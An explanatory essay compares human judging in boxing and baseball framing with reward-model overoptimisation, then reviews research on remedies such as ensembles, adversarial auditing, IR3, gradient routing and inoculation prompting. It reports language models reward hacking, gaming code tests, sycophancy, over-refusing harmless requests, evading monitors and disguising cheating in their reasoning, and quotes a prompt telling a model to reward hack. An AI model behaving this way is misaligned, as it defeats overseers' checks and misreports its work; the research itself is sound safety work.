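*Comparison of amateur boxing before and after the 2013 rules change* (2018) compared video of 29 Olympic bouts from before the change with 50 world championship bouts from after it. After the change, boxers threw and landed fewer punches, including fewer to the body. They defended more and moved their feet 20% more, typically stepping in to punch from long range and then retreating.

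If the old scoring had been the main reason body punches were rare, they should have become more common after the scoring changed. Removing the head guards may have outweighed the new incentive by making boxers more cautious. The study can't separate the effects of the two changes, and it also compares different competitions.

*Human behaviours associated with dominance in elite amateur boxing bouts* (Dunn, Humberstone and colleagues, 2017) examined what the new judging rewarded, using data on 26 men at the 2015 Australian championships. Winners and losers threw about the same number of punches, but winners landed about a third of theirs and losers about a quarter. Accuracy alone correctly classified 77% of the boxers as winners or losers, and adding style of movement raised this to 85%.

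Dunn and colleagues conclude that judges no longer decide by the number of punches landed, but their sample is too small to support that. Winners landed an average of 75 punches over three rounds and losers 58, a difference that wasn't statistically significant but could still have mattered to the judges.

The return to human judgment also brought back disputes over judging. AIBA removed some judges and referees during the 2016 Olympics after disputed decisions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Boxing chiefs KO several Olympic judges after review of controversial decisions* (2016). The Observer-Reporter reported that the American team's coach, Billy Walsh, who boxed at the 1988 Games, said he hadn't seen judging so bad since then and suggested the sport might need computer scoring again.

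The independent McLaren investigation later found serious integrity problems in Olympic boxing officiating. A new federation, World Boxing, has since taken over the Olympic sport and tightened the selection and oversight of judges, but it has kept the ten-point system. *Consistency of Judging Under the World Boxing 10-Point Must Scoring System* reports that there is still little evidence on how well elite judges agree when using it.

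## Catchers, umpires and the automated strike zone in baseball

Baseball still uses human umpires, but in 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, began letting players appeal some ball and strike calls to a camera system. Tracking systems have measured pitches since 2008, so researchers have an independent measurement of what the umpires are judging, which the studies of boxing and skating lacked.

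A pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher, who crouches behind a slab called home plate. When the batter doesn't swing, an umpire standing behind the catcher calls the pitch a *strike* if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above the plate, and a *ball* if it didn't. A swing that misses is also a strike. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

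### How a catcher earns extra strikes

The catcher touches the ball only after it has passed the plate, so under the rules nothing the catcher does can turn a ball into a strike. But catchers can still influence umpires by *framing*, which means catching a pitch near the edge of the zone with a slight movement of the glove that makes it look like a strike. The umpire is then a human scorer responding to a feature that the strike zone rule leaves out.

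Every MLB catcher throws right-handed and so wears the glove on the left hand, which makes pitches on that side easier to frame. *Lefty batters are dominating in 2026. Here’s why* (2026), an article on the league's website, explains that framing hurts left-handed batters most, because the catcher's left is the far edge of the plate for them.

Framing can help the umpire make the right call when the pitch is inside the zone. According to FanGraphs' *The Robo-Zone Could Make Catcher Defense More Valuable Than Ever*, the best framers get strikes on nearly 90% of edge pitches inside the zone, but on fewer than 20% of those outside it. Catchers care more about the pitches inside the zone. Framing is gaming only when it gets a strike on a pitch outside the zone, though either strike is worth the same to the team.

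### Putting a value on framing

To measure framing, analysts first estimate the probability $p_i$ that umpires would call pitch $i$ a strike, given where it crossed the plate and other factors such as whether the batter is left-handed. They then compare this with the actual call $s_i$, which is 1 for a strike and 0 for a ball:

$$\text{framing runs} = 0.125 \sum_i (s_i - p_i)$$

An extra strike is worth an average of 0.125 runs, baseball's unit of scoring. If a pitch has a 46% chance of being called a strike, the catcher gains 0.54 of a strike when the umpire calls one and loses 0.46 otherwise. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, also adjusts for the ballpark and the pitcher.

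The catcher gets credit for whatever the model fails to explain, so an error in the model can look like skill. Called Third, a baseball analysis site, reports an AUC of 0.980 for a model that uses only pitch location. This means the model gives a random called strike a higher strike probability than a random called ball 98% of the time. But most pitches are easy to call, so a model with a high AUC may still be inaccurate at the edges of the zone, where framing matters.

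*Catcher Framing* estimates Patrick Bailey of the San Francisco Giants at 25 runs above average in 2025 and Edgar Quero of the Chicago White Sox at 13 below. At 0.125 runs per strike, that 38-run gap equals about 300 strikes in one season. Framing helped make Bailey the most valuable fielder in the league.

Figures like these gave teams a reason to hire good framers and coach the rest. FanGraphs notes that the gap between good and bad framers has been shrinking since analysts first measured it. This would happen if teams acted on the figures, but also if umpires became harder to influence.

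### Two challenges per team

Under the new system, the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by tapping their head immediately after the pitch, without advice from teammates or coaches. A camera review then decides the call in about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it is wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpires are here* adds that a team with none left gets one for each extra inning played to break a tie.

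The cameras also needed a more exact definition of a strike. The old zone depended on the batter's stance and ran from just below the kneecap to midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. The new one is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. It is 17 inches wide and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height without shoes (about 19 to 39 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter). Batters can therefore no longer shrink their zone by crouching. MLB also delays the release of pitch locations to deter people from misusing them.

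Players must decide at once whether a challenge is worth the risk. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* values a lost challenge at 0.2 runs. If reversing the call would gain $v$ runs, the player should challenge when the probability of being right is at least

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + v}$$

For a call worth 0.3 runs, the player needs to be only 40% sure. For one worth 0.05 runs, the figure is 80%.

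### A season of challenges

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, and 5,686 succeeded, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That is about 2.3 reversed calls per game. The table adds a mid-June count by role from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

| Who challenged | Challenges by mid-June | Success by mid-June | Success, full season |
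|---|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 2,296 | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters | 2,064 | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 92 | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 4,452 | 53.3% | 54% |

Blum (2026), in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, reports that batters made 1.96 challenges per game in the regular season. That comes to about 4,760 challenges, of which they won about 2,330. Catchers and pitchers won about 3,350, so the fielding side had a net gain of about 1,000 strikes, worth roughly 125 runs across 30 teams. Before the season, FanGraphs had projected that batters would gain 93 runs, based on success rates in spring practice games. Using rates from Triple-A, the highest minor league, it correctly projected a gain for fielders, of 84 runs.

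Batters did better in the first 25 playoff games, winning 29 of 51 challenges, or 57%. With so few challenges, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Players choose which calls to challenge, so the 54% success rate does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. These choices also depend partly on what is at stake. By mid-June, teams with both challenges left had won 60% of those they made in the first inning but only 36% in the ninth, normally the last inning, when they would soon have no use for an unused challenge. They won 55% with no runners on base and 41% with the bases loaded.

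Many wrong calls went uncorrected. Baseball Savant calculates how many runs each player could have gained by challenging every wrong call against them while their team still had a challenge. The average catcher gained 40% of the available runs. Jonah Heim, the best challenger among catchers, gained 14.2 of a possible 26.8 runs, or 53%.

### Did framing lose its value?

FanGraphs came to doubt that challenges would hurt the best framers most, which had seemed plausible before the season because those catchers had the most undeserved strikes to lose. Winning a challenge is another way of earning a strike, so a catcher who was good at both framing and challenging could become more valuable than before.

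Results from Triple-A, which used the same challenge system in 2025, suggested that catchers would keep most of the benefit of framing. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026) reports that players challenged fewer than 7% of the edge pitches that batters didn't swing at. No catcher faced more than 91 challenges that season. At the batters' 45% success rate, a catcher who faced 91 challenges would lose about 41 strikes, or 5 runs, which is small compared with the 38-run gap between Bailey and Quero.

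Early MLB figures also suggested a modest loss. Verducci reported in Sports Illustrated that the Giants' catchers were getting 7% fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone than the year before. In late September, *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?* (Porat-Gibsh, 2026) compared the main catchers of the 12 playoff teams. Austin Wells of the New York Yankees was the best framer by a wide margin, at 6.57 runs above average, and won 63% of 130 challenges. J.T. Realmuto of the Philadelphia Phillies was an average framer, at −0.19 runs, but won 80% of 79 challenges. These samples are too small to show how much the gap between framers narrowed across the league, but they do show that framing still earned runs.

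Challenging pitches well was worth less than framing them well had been. Heim's challenges added 4.3 runs more than an average player would have gained from the same opportunities, while Bailey's framing had added 25 runs the year before. FanGraphs was right that catchers had a new way to add value, but that value would not replace what an elite framer lost.

Framing and challenging also seem to be largely separate skills. Among 121 Triple-A catchers, framing and success at challenging showed no relationship. FanGraphs' *Do Catchers Challenge Well Where They Frame Well?* (2026) found that catchers don't challenge best in the parts of the zone where they frame best.

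Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* suggests that some weak framers had high success rates early in the season because catchers who frame badly lose more real strikes, which gives them more good opportunities to challenge. A raw success rate therefore partly reflects bad framing. Luck also played a part. Carson Kelly of the Chicago Cubs led the early list at 86% and finished at 69%, and Tyler Stephenson of the Cincinnati Reds fell from 76% to 68%, though Realmuto rose from 78% to 81%. Some decline is normal among leaders picked after only a few dozen attempts each.

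The measurement of framing now depends on how analysts treat challenges. If an umpire calls a ball on a pitch with a 46% chance of being a strike, and the catcher challenges and wins, Baseball Savant subtracts 0.46 for framing and adds 1 for the challenge. The total is 0.54, the same as if the umpire had called a strike. Sports Info Solutions leaves the pitch out of its framing measure, so a weak framer who challenges well gets a better framing score even though his framing hasn't improved.

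### How umpires changed their calls

FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* compared the zones that umpires called up to 25 April in 2025 and in 2026, using the same batters. It drew the boundary where a pitch had a 50% chance of being called a strike. For a six-foot batter, the zone shrank from about 454 to 439 square inches, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 22 square inches for the decrease. The top of the zone dropped by about an inch and the bottom by half an inch. Umpires called strikes on 54.3% of fastballs just above the new upper limit in 2025 and 40.8% in 2026.

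Umpires were calling a smaller strike zone, and reversed calls had almost nothing to do with the shrinkage. When the analysis restored the umpires' original calls, the zone had shrunk slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. The umpires may have been trying to avoid public correction, but the league had also changed the definition of a strike, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Realmuto thought umpires had already improved in spring practice games because the cameras gave them immediate feedback.

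Umpires used to call a smaller zone when the batter had two strikes, although the rule doesn't mention the count. This difference has nearly disappeared, because the zone shrank by 8% with no strikes and by only 1% with two. A new definition of the zone doesn't easily explain that change. Umpires still responded to the count, however, since the zone did not shrink at all with three balls.

Much of the decline in undeserved strikes came before the challenge system. In 2010, umpires called strikes just off the low outside corner, where right-handed catchers find framing easiest, on 2.7% of all pitches to left-handed batters. The figure was 0.5% in 2025 and 0.4% in 2026. MLB grades its umpires on accuracy, and they had been moving towards the rulebook zone to prepare for the cameras. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, they got a record 92.83% of calls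 right in 2025, when the league also tightened its grading standards. Grading umpires may therefore have done more to limit framing than letting players challenge their calls.

Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that the site now judges calls by the new zone but has left its earlier figures unchanged. This makes umpires' accuracy in 2025 and 2026 hard to compare, because an umpire who made the same calls in both years could get different scores.

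### Auditing the umpire or replacing him

The challenge system checks only a small share of pitches. In Triple-A in 2025, players challenged about 1% of all pitches, and the cameras reversed the call on about 0.5%. A catcher can still gain from framing on every pitch that nobody challenges, and on every pitch once the other team has run out of challenges. If the cameras made every call, framing would be worth nothing, because they measure only the ball's position over the plate.

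Full automation would also apply the written definition of a strike to every pitch, along with any flaws in that definition. Readers commenting on the FanGraphs study say that MLB found such a flaw when it tried several automated zones in the minor leagues. A zone at the front of the plate, or one covering its full depth, counted some curving pitches as strikes because they brushed a corner on their way into the dirt, though most observers thought they should be balls. These readers say the league chose a flat zone at the middle of the plate because it came closest to what people expected. Their account is second-hand, but it fits the definition that MLB adopted.

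One reader liked the deeper zone because pitchers could learn to hit those corners. Athletes could practise for a fixed boundary until they found the easiest way to satisfy it, as with a force threshold in taekwondo. Under the challenge system, this flaw would affect only the few pitches that players contest, and umpires would still call the rest by judgment.

A small audit works better in baseball than it might elsewhere because every wrong call hurts someone who saw the pitch and wants the call reversed. Nobody is in that position when a reward model overrates an answer. The audit also had little effect on how often batters strike out. *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (Blum, 2026) reports nearly identical rates in 2025 and 2026.

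Blum also describes a 2026 trial in one of the two Triple-A leagues that let batters appeal to the cameras when an umpire ruled that they had swung and they thought they had stopped in time. The rate of swings and misses fell by 2.6 percentage points on curveballs, sliders and similar pitches, and by 3.6 points on changeups and other slower pitches. These drops are larger than one would expect from correcting a few random mistakes. The existing definition of a swing is ambiguous, so the cameras may have applied a more lenient standard than the umpires had. If so, some of the drop reflects a new rule rather than better judging.

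## Trials of remedies for reward models

A remedy that works at first may not last, because a policy can find the weaknesses of the repaired reward model. A convincing trial trains the policy against the remedy for long enough to find those weaknesses, then evaluates the result with a measure that was not used in training.

### Averaging several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score badly with the others. An *ensemble* combines their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. They fitted five proxies to the same comparisons, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. They then combined the five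 scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$R = \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

Suppose one of the five models has the bug from the earlier example, which adds 20 points to certain answers. Averaging the scores still adds 4 points to such an answer, while taking the lowest score adds none. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the third method subtracts 32 points because the models disagree. None of these methods helps if all five models have the bug.

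In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than a single proxy's. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the advantage grew to about 75%, though the plain average then overoptimised, unlike the two more cautious methods. Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it changes the policy. Over 3,000 steps, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

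Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, as Coste's did, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. When they used best-of-n to choose summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training score rose. This happened least with separately pretrained members, but there were more such declines when the scores came from a language model that had not learned from the same preferences.

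Some errors appeared in all five reward models in the ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. The five models had been trained on the same data, so they all gave these features high scores.

If each of $m$ reward models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

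$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

In the earlier example with normal errors, choosing the best of 100 answers gave an expected target of 1.77 with one scorer and would give 2.51 with a perfect one. Five scorers with independent errors would give 2.29. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would give 1.98, and even an unlimited number of such scorers would give only 2.05.

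Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Coste's gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bias that all the proxies learned from it would have counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more time to find the errors that the ensemble's members shared.

### Removing the effect of length

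Where developers know which feature a policy exploits, they can try to remove that feature's effect from the score. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs and trains them to separate length from the rest of the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares ODIN with several other remedies. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

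| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
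| Reward model refitted on an adversary's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ODIN removed most of the extra length. GPT-4o preferred ODIN's answers to the starting model's 62.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for answers from ordinary training. Since ODIN's answers were much shorter, a judge's bias towards longer answers can't explain this improvement.

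The sycophancy results are less impressive. Choosing between the starting model and the ordinarily trained one by coin toss for each prompt would give a sycophancy rate of about 51% and a helpfulness score of 62. The ensemble and ODIN did only slightly better. Much of their apparent success against sycophancy could come from the policy learning less overall.

Removing a feature can also go too far. In the maths tests described earlier, several newer reward models gave lower scores to correct answers for being wordy, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length. The strategy-robust rule in Kenya reduced the weights on easily changed behaviours rather than keeping them in full or dropping them.

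### Training against an adversary

Developers have to find a bias before they can remove it, and they can train a second policy to look for one. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, this policy, the *Hacker*, is trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network, the *Auditor*, uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Auditor is trained on answers that annotators preferred and on suspicious answers from the Hacker. The Hacker gets a higher reward when the Auditor mistakes its answer for a genuine one, and training alternates between the two.

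Developers then train the real policy with a modified reward:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severely the method penalises suspicious answers. In a test on high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula assumes that rewards are positive, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

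This method beat every other remedy in the table on all five measures, though its helpfulness score was slightly below that of ordinary training. It had similar advantages over the other remedies with two 7-billion-parameter models. A simpler method, refitting the reward model on the Hacker's answers, reduced code gaming from 56.9% to 32.3%. The rate was 18.4% with the full method.

Beigi and colleagues argue that refitting a reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually learn to exploit, while the Auditor keeps checking throughout training. But they stop updating the Auditor before they train the real policy, so the policy could learn to evade it too. They expect the Auditor to keep working because it has already faced an adversary trained to evade it. It still misclassified 4% to 9% of answers. A longer run, or a new Hacker trained against the finished Auditor, would test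 whether a policy can learn to produce the exploits the Auditor misses.

An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit gave some protection against others. Training it only on sycophancy cut the average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens. It reduced code gaming much less, from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

### Stopping early and capping the reward

Developers can also keep a flawed reward model and limit how much the policy exploits it. The KL penalty does this, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. Early stopping works when the target score rises before it falls and developers can measure the peak. In the earlier programming experiment, the score on the complete tests peaked near step 100, so stopping there would have kept most of the benefit. But a developer who had the complete tests could have trained on them instead.

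It is hard to know when to stop training without a measure of the target. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule is safe but gives up much of the reward. The right time to stop also depends on the exploit. In the trial of Adversarial Reward Auditing, the quality of shorter texts peaked early under ordinary training, sycophancy became a problem only after sustained training, and code gaming appeared earliest and most abruptly.

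A cap treats every score above some level as equal. Suppose that developers add one to the scorer whose bug gives 20 extra points to one answer in 1,000. Without the cap, the top-scoring answer of 1,000 has an expected target of 0.97. If the developers count every score above 3 as 3 and choose at random among the answers that reach it, they choose from about 17 ordinary answers and one buggy one, and the expected target rises to 1.66. If there were no bug, the same cap would lower the expected target from 2.29 to 1.75, because the highest-scoring answers would all get the same score.

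The cap works here because ordinary answers reach it more often than exploits do. In the trial of Adversarial Reward Auditing, exploits got high scores more often than genuine answers did. The answers that scored above 0.85 included 74 exploits and 32 genuine answers for sycophancy, and 303 exploits and 2 genuine answers for code. A cap at 0.85 would still have given exploits nearly all the top rewards for code.

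In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several limits on training alongside their own method. The table's first two columns of figures come from an experiment with a known true reward, and the last comes from a model that had become too cautious.

| Remedy | True reward | Training score minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Smaller policy updates | 3.68 | 1.55 | 20.1% |
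| Cap on the reward | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Penalty for length | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| IR3, exploited features ignored | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| IR3, exploited features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

Every limit helped a little, but each closed less than a third of the gap between the training score and the true reward. These limits slow the learning of both good and bad features. The KL penalty, for example, also lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 89.8% to 88.2%.

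### Separating exploited features from the rest of the reward

IR3 takes a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward model and estimates the reward that would explain how its behaviour changed. It collects answers from the policy before and after training, then trains a new network on sets of one answer from the trained policy and four from the original. The network learns to give the trained policy's answer the highest score, and that score is the estimate of the reward. In tests with known reward models, the network's rankings had correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones.

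A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's activity as a small number of active features, then splits this score into separate contributions:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, $\omega_i$ is its fixed weight and $c$ is a constant. The researchers supply examples of known exploits, typically 100 to 500. They flag any feature that raises the score on these examples and whose average contribution is at least two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to write at length, IR3 flagged 22 features, including repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

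Suppose a long answer earns 2 points from ordinary features and 1.5 from flagged ones, while a concise answer earns 2 and 0.1. Under the original score, the long answer wins by 3.5 to 2.1. If developers ignore the flagged features, the two answers tie. If they subtract half of the flagged contribution instead of adding it, the concise answer wins by 1.95 to 1.25. They then retrain the policy on the corrected score.

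This second approach reduced the gap in the table by 78% and cut refusals of harmless requests by almost two thirds, without making the model more likely to help with harmful ones. The comparison somewhat favours IR3, because it had labelled examples of the failures it was tested on, while general limits such as the KL penalty did not. IR3 also can't prevent a failure during the original training, and someone has to recognise the exploit before IR3 can find the features responsible.

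The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. The policy trained against the corrected reward, but the researchers measured the same kinds of exploit they had set out to remove. A much longer run might uncover new errors in the reconstructed reward, which is itself a learned scoring model.

### How penalties can teach undetected hacks

Subtracting points for the hacks a monitor detects during training can make undetected hacks more common. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point and each of two hacks earns 1.1, but the monitor can detect only one of the hacks. A penalty of 2 lowers the detected hack's reward to −0.9 and leaves the other at 1.1. The undetected hack now earns the most, so training reinforces it, even if the policy doesn't understand the monitor.

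Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. Their monitor detected only one of three kinds of hack. When they penalised that kind, the model stopped using it but used another kind on about 26% of the problems. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty. A developer who looked only at the score and the monitor's reports would have thought the model had stopped hacking.

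Developers can avoid this trade-off by fixing the task, if they can find the loophole. After cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not anticipated, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. It also said reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### Confining hacks to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Anthropic and the research programme MATS, propose using the monitor without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer. The *retain adapter* is meant to learn the intended behaviour, and the *forget adapter* the hacks. Together they add less than 1% to the size of the 8-billion-parameter model.

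During training, the model answers each problem with both adapters switched on and receives the ordinary reward, even for a hack. Both adapters learn from the answer unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the forget adapter learns, with an update twice as large. The doubling keeps the total pressure towards the hack roughly the same, since a weaker update would act like a mild penalty and favour hacks that the monitor misses.

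The researchers also train the model on some tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, so that this adapter learns to work without the forget adapter. For the arithmetic puzzles, they use a separate set of coding problems that can't be hacked in the same way. After training, they remove the forget adapter.

Before the researchers removed one of its two adapters, the model hacked on up to 38% of the puzzles. Afterwards it hacked on 1.6%, below its starting rate of 4.7%. Its solve rate on a version where hacking was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the researchers instead trained both adapters on every answer and then removed one, the model still hacked on about 22%, so the improvement depended on using the monitor to separate the updates.

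The kinds of hack that the monitor missed never became common. Ward and colleagues think this is because the detected hack already earned full reward, so training did little to push the model toward others. In other settings, a hack that the monitor misses updates both adapters, and GRAFT can fail if what the forget adapter has learned doesn't cover that hack. In one of six toy environments, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect raised the final hacking rate to about 60%.

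GRAFT can also fail if the model hacks so often that it never produces good answers to learn from. A penalty did slightly better in such a case. The toy experiments didn't test GRAFT entirely on its own, because a fifth of their training samples used the retain adapter alone with a penalty for detected hacks.

A larger trial used examples of other models' work instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRAFT to train a 32-billion-parameter model on coding tasks. Half of the examples contained hacks, and a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model cheated on none, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30%. The result comes from one training run, and zero in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had rates below 5%, so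 GRAFT's advantage was unclear.

In the arithmetic experiment, the policy had 200 steps of reinforcement learning to adapt to the monitor, and it gained nothing by evading the monitor. The trials end once the forget adapter is removed, so they don't show whether the model would quickly relearn the hacks if developers kept training it on the same flawed tasks. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were also simple programs with known blind spots, and Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail.

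In practice, it may not be clear what a monitor should label. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports an attempt to separate hacks without labelled examples by giving one adapter a head start towards hacking. The method suppressed about 63% of the hacking, whereas methods that used labels suppressed nearly all of it.

### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a model learns from hacking, even if the model keeps hacking during training. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that permits or requests the hack, then remove it before the model is used. One such prompt includes the words "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and an explanation that this will help researchers find flaws in the training tasks.

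In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues described earlier, models given permission to cheat still did so but misbehaved much less in other ways. A summary by Failure First puts the reduction at 75% to 90%. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculated models that hacked scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack.

The wording has to be present during the training itself. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model beforehand on invented documents stating that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed that belief consistently, even in a debate, and approved of its own hacks, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

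Inoculation is less reliable at preventing the hack from returning. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, inoculated models hacked less after the prompt was gone, but still more than GRAFT's models. When only half of the problems could be hacked, the two methods did equally well, possibly because the model learned more about solving problems honestly from the half it couldn't hack.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that forbidding reward hacking in the prompt delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they trained four models for 500 steps with prompts that described ways to cheat, and some of the prompts also forbade cheating. Because the prohibitions delayed cheating, they might have looked fully effective in a shorter trial. The models often hid or disguised the cheating in their written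 reasoning. One model could still identify the methods as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

Inoculation has a similar problem, because the model trains with an instruction that permits the misbehaviour, and researchers remove it only for testing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave wider misbehaviour that appears only when particular cues are in the context. Researchers could check for this by testing inoculated models with prompts that resemble the training instruction but permit nothing harmful, and by continuing to train the models after removing the instruction.
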